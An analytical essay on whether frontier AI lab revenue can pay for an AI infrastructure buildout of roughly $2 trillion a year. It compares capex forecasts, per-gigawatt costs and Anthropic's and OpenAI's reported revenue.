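# Can AI revenue pay for the AI buildout? Frontier lab income against two trillion dollars a year of infrastructure spending

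## The claim that AI spending outruns AI revenue

The AI buildout is the worldwide construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants, plus the chips themselves, to train and run artificial intelligence. Much of the new capacity goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier labs, which train the most capable models and sell access to them. Both earn far less than the buildout costs. Dylan Patel described this gap in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (no relation).

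Dwarkesh asked why the supply of AI chips does not grow faster. He suggested that if the top labs together took in a trillion dollars in 2027, they could surely spare $10 billion to widen a bottleneck such as the mirrors inside the most advanced chipmaking machines. Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, answered that the labs' revenue would be in the hundreds of billions, while capital expenditure, or capex (money spent in a year on assets that last several years), would be "like $2 trillion". He got there by adding up four supply chains: about $200 billion for wafer fabrication equipment (the machines that chip factories use), more than $200 billion each for data centres and accelerators (chips built for AI calculation), and an amount he did not specify for energy. He concluded that the labs' cash flows cannot yet fund all this. Dwarkesh replied that they never will, because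 a growing business should keep spending more than it takes in, and Patel agreed that "you reinvest".

The $2 trillion is a round number that Patel gave in a conversation, and his estimates are inconsistent. Near the start, he gives a little over $1 trillion for 2026 and "more than $2 trillion" for 2028, but he afterwards gives $2 trillion for 2027. Later still, he gives "$3 or $4 trillion" for 2028, expressly including data centres, energy and chip factories. His first figure for 2028 may cover only the computers, but he does not explain. It seems safest to treat $2 trillion as the right order of magnitude for 2027, though spending may not reach that figure until 2028.

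SemiAnalysis also has a commercial stake in the subject. Its sales page, *Latest across your models*, lists fourteen forecasting models for buyers including cloud companies, chip companies and investors. Selling to them gives the firm unusually detailed data, but most of these customers gain from a large buildout. One investor, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, thinks the firm's forecast for 2027 is far too high. He expects about 25 gigawatts of new data centre capacity, measured by power draw, while SemiAnalysis expects 43. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, reply that 40 campuses already at an advanced stage of construction will alone deliver more than 24 gigawatts that year.

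In November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of accelerator spending from $775 billion to $627 billion for 2027, and from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion for 2028, according to *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网. If nothing else in Patel's sum changed, his 2027 total would fall by about $150 billion, or 7 percent, and spending would still outrun revenue. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) lists slower growth in the labs' recurring revenue among the reasons for the cut, along with tighter financing and delayed data centres. Spending and revenue are therefore linked, and when the labs' sales grow more slowly than expected, forecasters lower their spending estimates too.

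### From the user's dollar to the chip factory

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study of the industry's structure, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) write that customers usually pay for AI models by the amount of text processed or by monthly or annual subscription. They also observe that several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own no large data centres and buy their computing from cloud companies.

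OpenAI paid Microsoft more in 2025 than it received from customers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's audited results for that year, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft roughly $1.25 for every dollar of revenue, which it could do only because investors made up the difference.

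The cloud company spends its income on electricity and on accelerators, which it buys from a chip designer such as Nvidia, often through a server maker. The designer pays a chip manufacturer, typically TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. The manufacturer buys its machines from equipment makers such as ASML and Applied Materials. Separately, the power supplier sells electricity to the data centre and has to build plants to generate it.

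| Who pays | Who receives | For what | How the payer records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business user | Frontier lab | Subscription or metered use | Running cost |
| Frontier lab | Cloud company | Rented computing | Running cost |
| Cloud company | Chip designer, builders | Accelerators, data centres | Capex |
| Cloud company | Power supplier | Electricity | Running cost |
| Power supplier | Turbine makers, builders | Power plants | Capex |
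| Chip designer | Chip factory | Finished chips | Cost of the goods it sells |
| Chip factory | Equipment maker | Wafer fabrication equipment | Capex |

Capex appears in three rows, and the lab is not the payer in any of them. A lab that rents computers for a month records the rent as a running cost of that month, because it has nothing to keep afterwards. The owner keeps the computers, so it records their purchase as capex and spreads the cost over the years it uses them, which accountants call amortisation or depreciation. Carpinelli and colleagues identify this as the most critical of a cloud company's costs.

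Renting computing power can sharply reduce a lab's reported profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a $567 million operating loss in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. The $5 billion of short-term computing counted in full against the third quarter. If Anthropic had instead bought $5 billion of machines and spread their cost evenly over five years, only $250 million would have counted against that quarter. The company would have reported a comfortable profit despite spending the same $5 billion in cash.

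The division between labs that rent hardware and companies that own it is starting to weaken. Patel says that Anthropic is buying Google's accelerators, known as TPUs, and that OpenAI is working on its own chips, so some capital spending will move onto the labs' books.

Events also happen in the reverse of the payment order shown in the table. The chip factory has to buy its machines before it can make the accelerators, and the cloud company has to install the accelerators before it can rent them out. The user pays last, so someone has to cover the cost until then.

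### Cash flow in a small example

Take a small cloud company that collects $100 in rent from labs in a year and pays out $40 for electricity, staff and repairs. The remaining $60 is its *operating cash flow*, the cash that a business brings in from its operations before it buys long-lived assets. The company then spends $90 on servers that will start work next year, and this is its *capex*. Its *free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capex:

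$60 − $90 = −$30

Unless it has savings, the company must find that $30 from shareholders or lenders. Money from either is *outside capital*.

In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November for its stock-market listing, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. That would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees, or about 3 percent of $2 trillion in annual infrastructure spending. Existing shareholders planned to sell another 23.6 million shares in the same offering, but Anthropic would not receive the money from those.

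If the small company's $90 of servers bring in $25 a year, after running costs, for five years, they return $125. If rents fall and they bring in only $15 a year, they return $75, and the purchase was a mistake. Free cash flow in the year of purchase is −$30 in both cases.

In the example, the labs' free cash flow is calculated after subtracting the $100 of rent. That rent is income for the cloud company, which spent $60 of it on new servers. A lab with no free cash flow can therefore still be paying for a good part of the buildout through its rent. Because the rent is also cloud revenue, adding the labs' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts it twice.

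### Three questions inside the claim

People who disagree about whether AI revenue can pay for the buildout are often answering different questions.

The labs' free cash flow cannot pay this year's bill, and the gap is so large that the disputed details hardly matter. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $500 billion in 2027, which is within Patel's "hundreds of billions", and had no costs, they could pay only a quarter of $2 trillion. In reality, their costs absorb most or all of what they earn. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed and that it returned to an operating loss only a quarter after turning profitable.

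This comparison is odd, though, because it measures two companies' cash against every company's spending. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40 to 50 percent of the computing capacity that comes online in 2027. If spending is crudely split in the same proportion, their share is $800 billion to $1 trillion. The rest serves other users of AI chips, including Google and Meta, which run labs inside much larger businesses. Combined revenue of $500 billion would still not cover the two labs' share. But Dwarkesh's reply applies here too: a company that expects high returns on new computers has good reason to buy more of them than its own cash allows.

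**Can the whole industry's cash flow cover its spending?** Payments between companies in the industry cancel out, since a lab's rent is income for the cloud company, and the cloud company's chip order is income for Nvidia. The industry can then draw on the money users pay, plus whatever the large technology companies bring in from older businesses such as advertising, which together are much more than the labs' revenue. Patel says his firm's models have about $11 trillion of capex from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion paid from cash and $5 trillion borrowed. On those numbers, the industry's cash can cover a little more than half of its capex.

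Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, financed most of the earlier growth themselves, but Patel says that Google, Amazon and Meta now borrow on top of spending what they earn. In *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, the reporter 李 writes that the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told a conference in October 2026 that Meta and Google, once rich in spare cash, are using up large amounts of free cash flow on AI, and that some such companies may eventually have to sell shares to keep going.

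This year's cash flow is a poor guide to whether the assets will earn back their cost over their lives, partly because much of this year's spending buys capacity for later years. In an earlier 2026 interview with Patel, Dwarkesh calculated that the $600 billion of capex then forecast for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would rent close to 50 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year. That was far more than would come online in 2026, so he presumed that some of the money was paying for later capacity. The assets also have very different lifespans. Patel estimates that a data centre lasts 15 to 20 years and a power plant 30, while the chips in a data centre need replacing much sooner.

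Some evidence suggests that AI revenue could pay for the buildout. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that new AI data centres, once fully running, could generate annual sales comparable to the capex that built them, which implies a short payback. Their calculation uses computing usage and prices from around the start of 2026. A glut would change both, and they also list short replacement cycles and uncertain demand as risks.

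So whether the labs have enough cash to cover the spending does not settle whether the buildout pays off. The small cloud company above had negative free cash flow in both the good case and the bad one. A company with plenty of cash from advertising can also pay for a data centre outright and never earn the money back.

Earlier versions of the claim were about payback. In September 2023 an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia asked "Where is all the revenue?" His later essay, *AI's $600B Question*, recalls that he had found a "$125B hole" to fill for each year of capex at the 2023 level. This was the extra revenue that a year's worth of assets would have to bring in to justify their cost. Patel's gap is a shortage of cash within a single year. If companies doubled their orders tomorrow, that shortage would widen at once, whereas the payback would depend on what users spend on AI in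 2028 and for years after that.

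## Adding up one year of spending

A yearly total should include each long-lived asset once, at the price its owner paid. An accelerator passes through several companies on its way to the data centre, but only the cloud company keeps it, so only the cloud company's purchase belongs in the total.

The amounts Patel named in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview add up to little more than $600 billion. For his total to reach $2 trillion, accelerators, data centres and energy must cost far more than he specified. Other forecasts from 2026 can fill in the missing amounts.

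### The four layers

Forecasts from two large equipment makers support Patel's figure of $200 billion for the wafer fabrication equipment that chip manufacturers buy. KLA expects the market to exceed that amount in 2027, up from the mid-$150 billions in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *KLA's 2027 Outlook Places the Wafer-Equipment Market Above $200 Billion* (2026). Lam Research also expects more than $200 billion in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) notes that a shortage of clean-room space and components could limit sales. Both companies have some reason to be optimistic because they sell these machines. In July the industry's trade association, SEMI (2026), forecast $143.9 billion for 2026 and growth of 21.8 percent in 2027, which gives about $175 billion. It did not expect the market to reach $200 billion until 2028.

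Much of this equipment makes chips for phones, cars and other products. Gartner (2026) estimates that AI data centres' share of the world's chip revenue will rise from 36.5 percent in 2026 to 53 percent by 2030. Patel counts the full $200 billion, but if the share is about 40 percent in 2027, AI's part is about $80 billion.

Servers are the largest layer of spending. Cloud companies buy most accelerators inside complete servers, along with memory and ordinary processors. The market researcher TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Server revenue includes accelerators, for which SemiAnalysis's reduced 2027 forecast is $627 billion.

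Cloud companies either own their data-centre buildings, including the cooling and electrical equipment, or lease them from developers. The cost of these buildings is harder to estimate, and two methods give quite different answers. One applies the spending split of Google's parent, Alphabet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35 percent into data centres. At that ratio, $920 billion of servers would go with about $495 billion of buildings.

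The other method starts from electrical power. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), assumes that a data centre costs $15 million per megawatt before any servers go in. Older cloud facilities cost about $10 million per megawatt, and the newest designs can cost up to $20 million. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and 50 in 2027. At $15 million per megawatt, the buildings for the 50 gigawatts added in 2027 would cost $750 billion. Alphabet's ratio may be too low for the whole industry, since Alphabet also leases data centres that other companies pay to build.

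Utilities and other power companies build most of the energy supply, although some data-centre owners install their own gas turbines. Lee and Greenbaum assume $2,500 per kilowatt of new power, or $125 billion for 50 gigawatts. The true amount may be lower, because existing power plants can supply some of the new sites.

| Layer | Who spends | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
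| Wafer fabrication equipment, all chips | Chip manufacturers | 155 | 200 |
| AI servers | Cloud companies | 479 | 920 |
| Buildings and cooling | Cloud companies, developers | 258–450 | 495–750 |
| Energy supply | Power companies, data-centre owners | 75 | 125 |
| **Total** | | **967–1,159** | **1,740–1,995** |

The 2026 range includes Patel's "little bit over a trillion dollars", and the top of the 2027 range is almost exactly his $2 trillion. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be, because the energy layer and the higher figure for buildings both use his gigawatt figures.

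### Counting each asset once

Suppose a chip factory spends $100 on machines that last five years. Each year it sells $50 of chips to a chip designer, and $20 of that covers one year's share of the machines' cost. The designer sells the finished accelerators to a cloud company for $200. The cloud company also spends $100 on a building.

1. The cloud company's capex is $200 + $100 = $300.
2. The designer's $200 of revenue is the same money as the cloud company's $200 purchase, and the factory's $50 of revenue is part of it. Adding either one to the $300 counts the accelerators twice.
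3. The factory's $100 of machines is a separate outlay. The two companies together spend $300 + $100 = $400 on long-lived assets this year.
4. AI users have to pay back only the $300. The price of the accelerators already includes $20 for the machines, and over five years those charges repay the full $100.

The factory's machines count toward the cash the buildout needs in a given year, but not toward what AI users must eventually repay. Utilities likewise recover the cost of power plants through electricity bills, so a calculation that already includes those bills as a running cost should leave out the plants. On the 2027 figures above, the cash needed is $1.7 trillion to $2.0 trillion, while the cost to recover from users is $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion, depending on what buildings cost and how power plants are counted.

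Adding Nvidia's revenue to hyperscalers' capex would count some spending twice. Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Of this, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so their capex already includes it. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. At that rate, these customers spend $190 billion a year, most of which is missing from totals that cover only the largest cloud companies.

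Leases can put one data centre on two companies' books. Meta owns 20 percent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and other investors will pay about $33 billion of that. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start leasing the buildings in 2028 and 2029. If Meta then records the leases as capex, a running total that includes both the construction spending and the leases will count much of the same construction twice.

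Counting future orders can cause a similar error. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capex for the year. These commitments cover several years, and each purchase will enter capex when Alphabet makes it.

### Why the published totals differ

Most published totals cover a short list of companies, and the lists differ. The shortest list in common use is Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald adds up their October guidance for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. He quotes no dollar figures from the companies for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

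Stock analysts forecast a similar figure for the four companies in 2027, $1.04 trillion on average, according to a note by the investment bank Jefferies summarised in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That is about 40 percent more than the guidance for 2026, but the companies already spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, a yearly rate of over $840 billion. Still, Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

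Adding Oracle makes five companies. A Goldman Sachs team expects them to spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, while other analysts forecast $1.1 trillion on average, according to البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). The credit rating agency S&P also includes SpaceX, which builds data centres and rents out computing power. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes S&P's study of these six companies, but gives the $1.3 trillion only in its headline, without a breakdown.

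TrendForce leaves out SpaceX and adds four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Its October forecast for the resulting nine companies is $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, which exceeds Goldman's totals by $157 billion and at least $300 billion. The Chinese companies' spending would have to roughly double in 2027 to account for the whole difference. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected their spending to grow by more than 80 percent in 2026, so doubling in 2027 is possible. But it seems more likely that TrendForce also has higher forecasts for the American companies than Goldman does. TrendForce attributes part of its higher forecast to advance payments that some suppliers now ask for, which move spending into an earlier year.

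The highest estimate is Morgan Stanley's $1.641 trillion for eight companies in 2027, reported in Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*. The count of eight comes from the article's text, although its headline has four.

The date of a forecast can matter as much as its coverage. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast that the same nine companies would spend $830 billion in 2026. By October, with three-quarters of the year over, the forecast was $127 billion higher.

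Company totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's capex pays for warehouses as well as computers, and its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Worldwide totals for data centres likewise include ordinary servers. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports one such total, the research firm Dell'Oro's estimate of more than $1 trillion for 2026.

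Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre sales rather than from company budgets. They assume that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on AI computing, then add the buildings and power that the chips need. This gives $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. The method usefully covers every buyer and excludes warehouses and ordinary servers, but the sales forecasts date from March 2026.

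Newer sales figures raise the result to about $1.0 trillion a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was $430 billion at a yearly rate. Dividing by 0.75 gives $574 billion for all AI computing, which is enough for about 26 gigawatts at Lee and Greenbaum's prices. The buildings and power for 26 gigawatts cost about $450 billion more. The old inputs therefore seem to explain most of the gap between Lee and Greenbaum's estimate and TrendForce's. The $1.6 trillion for 2031 also looks low, since TrendForce now expects nine companies to spend nearly that much in 2027.

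| Forecaster | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance, October | 4 US companies | $720–740 billion | No figure | Fitzgerald |
| Analysts' average, November | 4 US companies | – | $1.04 trillion | 金融界 |
| Goldman Sachs, September | 5 US companies | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | البيان |
| S&P, August | 6 US companies | – | Over $1.3 trillion | Gibson |
| TrendForce, October | 9 companies, 4 of them Chinese | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | EconoTimes |
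| Morgan Stanley, November | 8 companies | – | $1.64 trillion | Insider Monkey |
| Goldman Sachs, chip-based, May | AI computing, buildings and power | $765 billion | – | Lee and Greenbaum |

Forecasters disagree much more about 2028. The average forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises only from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $1.2 trillion in 2028 and then stays near that level until 2030. Goldman expects $1.4 trillion from its five companies in 2028, and Morgan Stanley expects $1.76 trillion from its eight. Patel's forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion for that year has wider coverage, but that alone can hardly explain the difference, so he must also expect much faster growth.

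### What a gigawatt costs

Multiplying the capacity added by the cost of a gigawatt gives a check that does not depend on any company's budget. The unit costs in Lee and Greenbaum are enough for the calculation. They assume that each accelerator, with its share of the server, costs $80,500 and draws 3 kilowatts. A data centre also needs electricity for cooling, so they assume that the whole site draws 1.2 times as much power as the chips. For a site that draws one gigawatt:

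- **Servers:** 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 3 kW ≈ 278,000 accelerators, which cost $22.4 billion
- **Building and cooling:** 1,000 MW × $15 million = $15 billion
- **Power supply:** 1,000,000 kW × $2,500 = $2.5 billion
- **Total:** about $40 billion

Some forecasts count only the power that reaches the chips. A gigawatt measured this way needs a 1.2-gigawatt site, which costs about $48 billion. An older estimate, from Dwarkesh Podcast's 2025 essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, is similar. The essay prices a 132-kilowatt Nvidia server rack at $3.9 million, or about $30 billion per gigawatt. It puts chips at 60 to 70 percent of a data centre's capex, so the full cost would be $43 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

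At $40 billion per gigawatt, Patel's 30 gigawatts cost $1.2 trillion in 2026, and his 50 gigawatts cost $2.0 trillion in 2027. Neither figure includes wafer fabrication equipment. Both are higher than the totals for the matching layers in the earlier table, which are $0.8 trillion to $1.0 trillion for 2026 and $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion for 2027.

The difference comes mainly from the servers. At Lee and Greenbaum's prices, TrendForce's $479 billion of AI servers would fill only 21 gigawatts in 2026, and its $920 billion would fill only 41 in 2027. Either Patel's gigawatt estimates are too high or TrendForce's server revenue estimates are too low. The 43 gigawatts SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027 would cost $1.7 trillion, and Brad Gerstner's 25 would cost $1.0 trillion.

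Another TrendForce estimate, for 2026, offers some support for Patel. TrendForce expected the installed capacity of all data centres to grow 29 percent that year, to about 155 gigawatts, according to a press release reposted by ohsem.me (2026). That is an increase of about 35 gigawatts, which is enough to include Patel's 30 if AI accounts for nearly all of the growth.

This method also leaves out the delay between paying for capacity and opening it. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and Patel expects 70 gigawatts to open in 2028. If owners bought servers for 50 gigawatts in 2027 but paid for the buildings and power needed for the 70 gigawatts opening in 2028, they would spend $2.3 trillion that year.

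### Chip factories and the revenue they make possible

Chip factories account for a small part of the total spending relative to the revenue that depends on them. Dwarkesh told Patel that about $6 billion of factory capex can produce the chips for one new gigawatt every year. He had used a language model to estimate from SemiAnalysis's data that the equipment would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, then added clean rooms and buildings.

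Dwarkesh estimated that a gigawatt brings in $100 billion of revenue a year. The factory supplies one gigawatt a year for five years. The first brings in revenue for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion in revenue. Even after assigning half of this to other companies in the chain, he found that revenue was more than 100 times the factory's cost.

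Patel objected that many other companies need to be paid along the way. Five gigawatts of data centres cost about $200 billion, more than 30 times as much as the factory. The revenue figure is also high. Patel's highest figure for Anthropic was $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, which would halve the five-year revenue to $750 billion. That is still 125 times the cost of the factory, but less than four times the cost of the factory and data centres together. The revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and research.

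The same estimate gives a second way to find AI's share of the equipment layer. Factories keep producing for years, so chipmakers mainly need new ones when yearly output rises. Patel expects additions to grow from 50 gigawatts in 2027 to 70 in 2028. Factories for the extra 20 gigawatts would cost about $120 billion, including $60 billion to $80 billion of equipment. The equipment figure is close to the $80 billion that Gartner's revenue share implies.

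If chipmakers doubled their spending on AI factories, they would therefore add only about 6 percent to a $2 trillion total. The larger effect would come later, when cloud companies had to buy the extra chips and build data centres for them.

### How much of the growth is higher prices

Part of the increase in spending pays for higher component prices rather than more capacity. Memory prices have risen the most. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM, a server's working memory, rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and forecasts a further rise of about 270 percent in 2026. Together these increases would make the price about six times what it was in mid-2025. Gartner (2026) forecast a smaller rise of 125 percent in 2026, but its forecast dates from April and covers all kinds of DRAM.

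TrendForce also estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The second figure is hard to believe. When TrendForce published it in August, its 2027 capex forecast for nine companies was about $1.3 trillion, and 68 percent of that is $884 billion. That would be most of the world's memory spending that year, which Gartner expects to be a little over $1 trillion, including memory in phones and personal computers. The estimate also conflicts with Alphabet's budget, in which all servers and networking take only 65 percent. Memory is clearly pushing spending up, but probably by much less than the 68 percent estimate implies.

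The server forecasts separate price from quantity more clearly. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow by 92 percent in 2027 and the number of servers by almost 36 percent, which implies that revenue per server will rise by about 41 percent. If revenue per server stayed the same, total revenue would reach about $650 billion instead of $920 billion. So roughly $270 billion of the $441 billion increase would come from more expensive servers.

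Some of that $270 billion does buy capacity, because the newer servers are larger and more powerful. If Patel's gigawatt figures are right, server spending per gigawatt rises only 15 percent, from $16.0 billion in 2026 to $18.4 billion in 2027. By this measure, most of the growth in spending buys additional capacity. Performance per gigawatt is rising too, so spending per unit of computing may even fall.

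Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its May capex outlook of $190 billion to more expensive components, according to TrendForce. That is 13 percent, close to the 15 percent rise per gigawatt, although the two figures cover different periods.

Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to have little effect on total spending through 2031, because new factories should eventually bring them down. But a forecast for 2027 alone has to account for the memory shortage. Their estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt is based on early 2026 prices, so the current cost is probably somewhat higher.

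### Which definition gives $2 trillion

The four layers total $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion for 2026. For 2027, a reasonable range is $1.7 trillion to $2.0 trillion, but the total depends heavily on how much capacity opens. Data centres and wafer fabrication equipment would together cost only about $1.2 trillion with Gerstner's 25 gigawatts, but $2.2 trillion with Patel's 50 gigawatts at Lee and Greenbaum's unit costs.

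No published total for a group of companies reaches $2 trillion in 2027. To reach that amount, a total has to include every buyer in the world, new power plants, and equipment for all kinds of chips, and assume close to 50 gigawatts of new capacity. Patel's figure is therefore an estimate of the cash that the whole supply chain will spend in one year. It overstates what AI users must repay, because it counts chip-factory equipment already included in the price of servers, as well as equipment for chips unrelated to AI.

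## Measuring what the AI labs earn

In November 2026, three different figures for Anthropic's annual revenue were all correct. Its revenue was $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Its latest quarter multiplied by four gives $68 billion, and by the company's own measure it was bringing in $81 billion a year at the end of October. Headlines about OpenAI mix the same kinds of figure, so a combined total needs to use the same kind for both labs. The two labs also count sales through cloud partners differently.

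### Run-rate against recognised revenue

*Recognised revenue* is revenue that accounting rules allow a company to book for a finished period. If a customer pays for a year in advance, the company books one-twelfth each month. Signed contracts do not count until the company delivers the service. Anthropic had $13.8 billion in signed contracts at the end of September, according to Sacra's research profile *Anthropic*.

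*Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, sets out the formula in Anthropic's filing. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Usage brought in 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21 percent. If the mix was the same in October, the $81 billion breaks down like this:

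- **Usage:** $4.92 billion × 13 = $64 billion
- **Subscriptions:** $1.42 billion × 12 = $17 billion

The $81 billion run-rate is based on about $6.3 billion of actual sales over four weeks, so anything unusual in those weeks is multiplied by twelve or thirteen. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks Anthropic's announcements, repeats an extreme case from an anonymous consultant, whose client forgot to set usage limits for its employees and spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That mistake alone would add about $6 billion to the run-rate.

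Anthropic cautions that its run-rate uses internal data that no outsider has verified, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes. The figure can also include sales to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. The company estimates that these customers brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or about $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic will lose some of that income if it enforces its rules more strictly.

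### Why Anthropic's figures differ

Anthropic told investors on 14 October that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, replaced this with an unaudited figure of $16.956 billion, Rijo reports. Annualized, the newer figure is $67.8 billion, but Ehsan calculates that the run-rate on 30 September was about $71 billion.

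Both can be right, because the quarter averages July, August and September, while the run-rate describes September alone. Sacra gives a run-rate of $65 billion for July. If August was halfway between July and September, at $68 billion, the three months should have brought in:

($65 billion + $68 billion + $71 billion) ÷ 12 = $17.0 billion

That is almost exactly what Anthropic booked, so its run-rate does not seem to have overstated its sales in that quarter.

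When sales grow steadily, sales in the middle month of a quarter are close to the quarter's monthly average, so the run-rate at the end of the quarter should exceed four times the quarter's revenue by about one month's growth. The gap was 5 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and nearly 60 percent in the first quarter, when Anthropic was growing much faster.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Multiplied by four | Run-rates near that time |
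|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | About $9 billion, end of 2025 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion, 12 February; over $30 billion, 6 April |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | Over $47 billion, May |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion, July; about $71 billion, 30 September |
| Q4 2026 | Not yet reported | – | $81 billion, 31 October |

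The recognised revenue figures come from the prospectus and its amendments. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the full year's $4.585 billion minus the first nine months' $2.545 billion. The four completed quarters add up to Anthropic's $35 billion of revenue in the year to September. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

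Willison mentions that the journalist Ed Zitron strongly doubted Anthropic's $30 billion run-rate for April. The second-quarter revenue in the prospectus now provides a way to check it. Run-rates of $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May would mean revenue of $6.4 billion over those two months. June would have had to bring in the quarter's other $5.1 billion, a run-rate of $62 billion, which fits well between the figures for May and July.

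The same check rules out some press reports of September 2026 that put Anthropic's run-rate above $100 billion. At that pace, revenue would have been at least $8.3 billion in September. July revenue was about $5.4 billion, which would leave only $3.2 billion of the quarter's total for August. Sales would have had to fall by 40 percent in one month and then more than double in the next. Anthropic's own run-rate figure was $81 billion at the end of October.

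October is harder to judge. The run-rate rose by $10 billion, or 14 percent, that month, after growing by 4 or 5 percent a month since July. Ehsan points out that one strong month can quickly push the figure up. If Anthropic kept up the October pace until the end of the year, it would book about $20 billion in the fourth quarter. A much lower result would suggest that October was unusual.

Growth had been slowing before then. Nolan reports that revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. The dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies the third quarter as the first in the filing's series to add less revenue than the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts explain a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and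 without them growth would have been about 52 percent.

### OpenAI's leaked figures

OpenAI has put off any stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its recent figures come from leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the $10 billion figure to one person familiar with what the company told investors. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) adds that second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion and the run-rate reached about $50 billion at the end of September.

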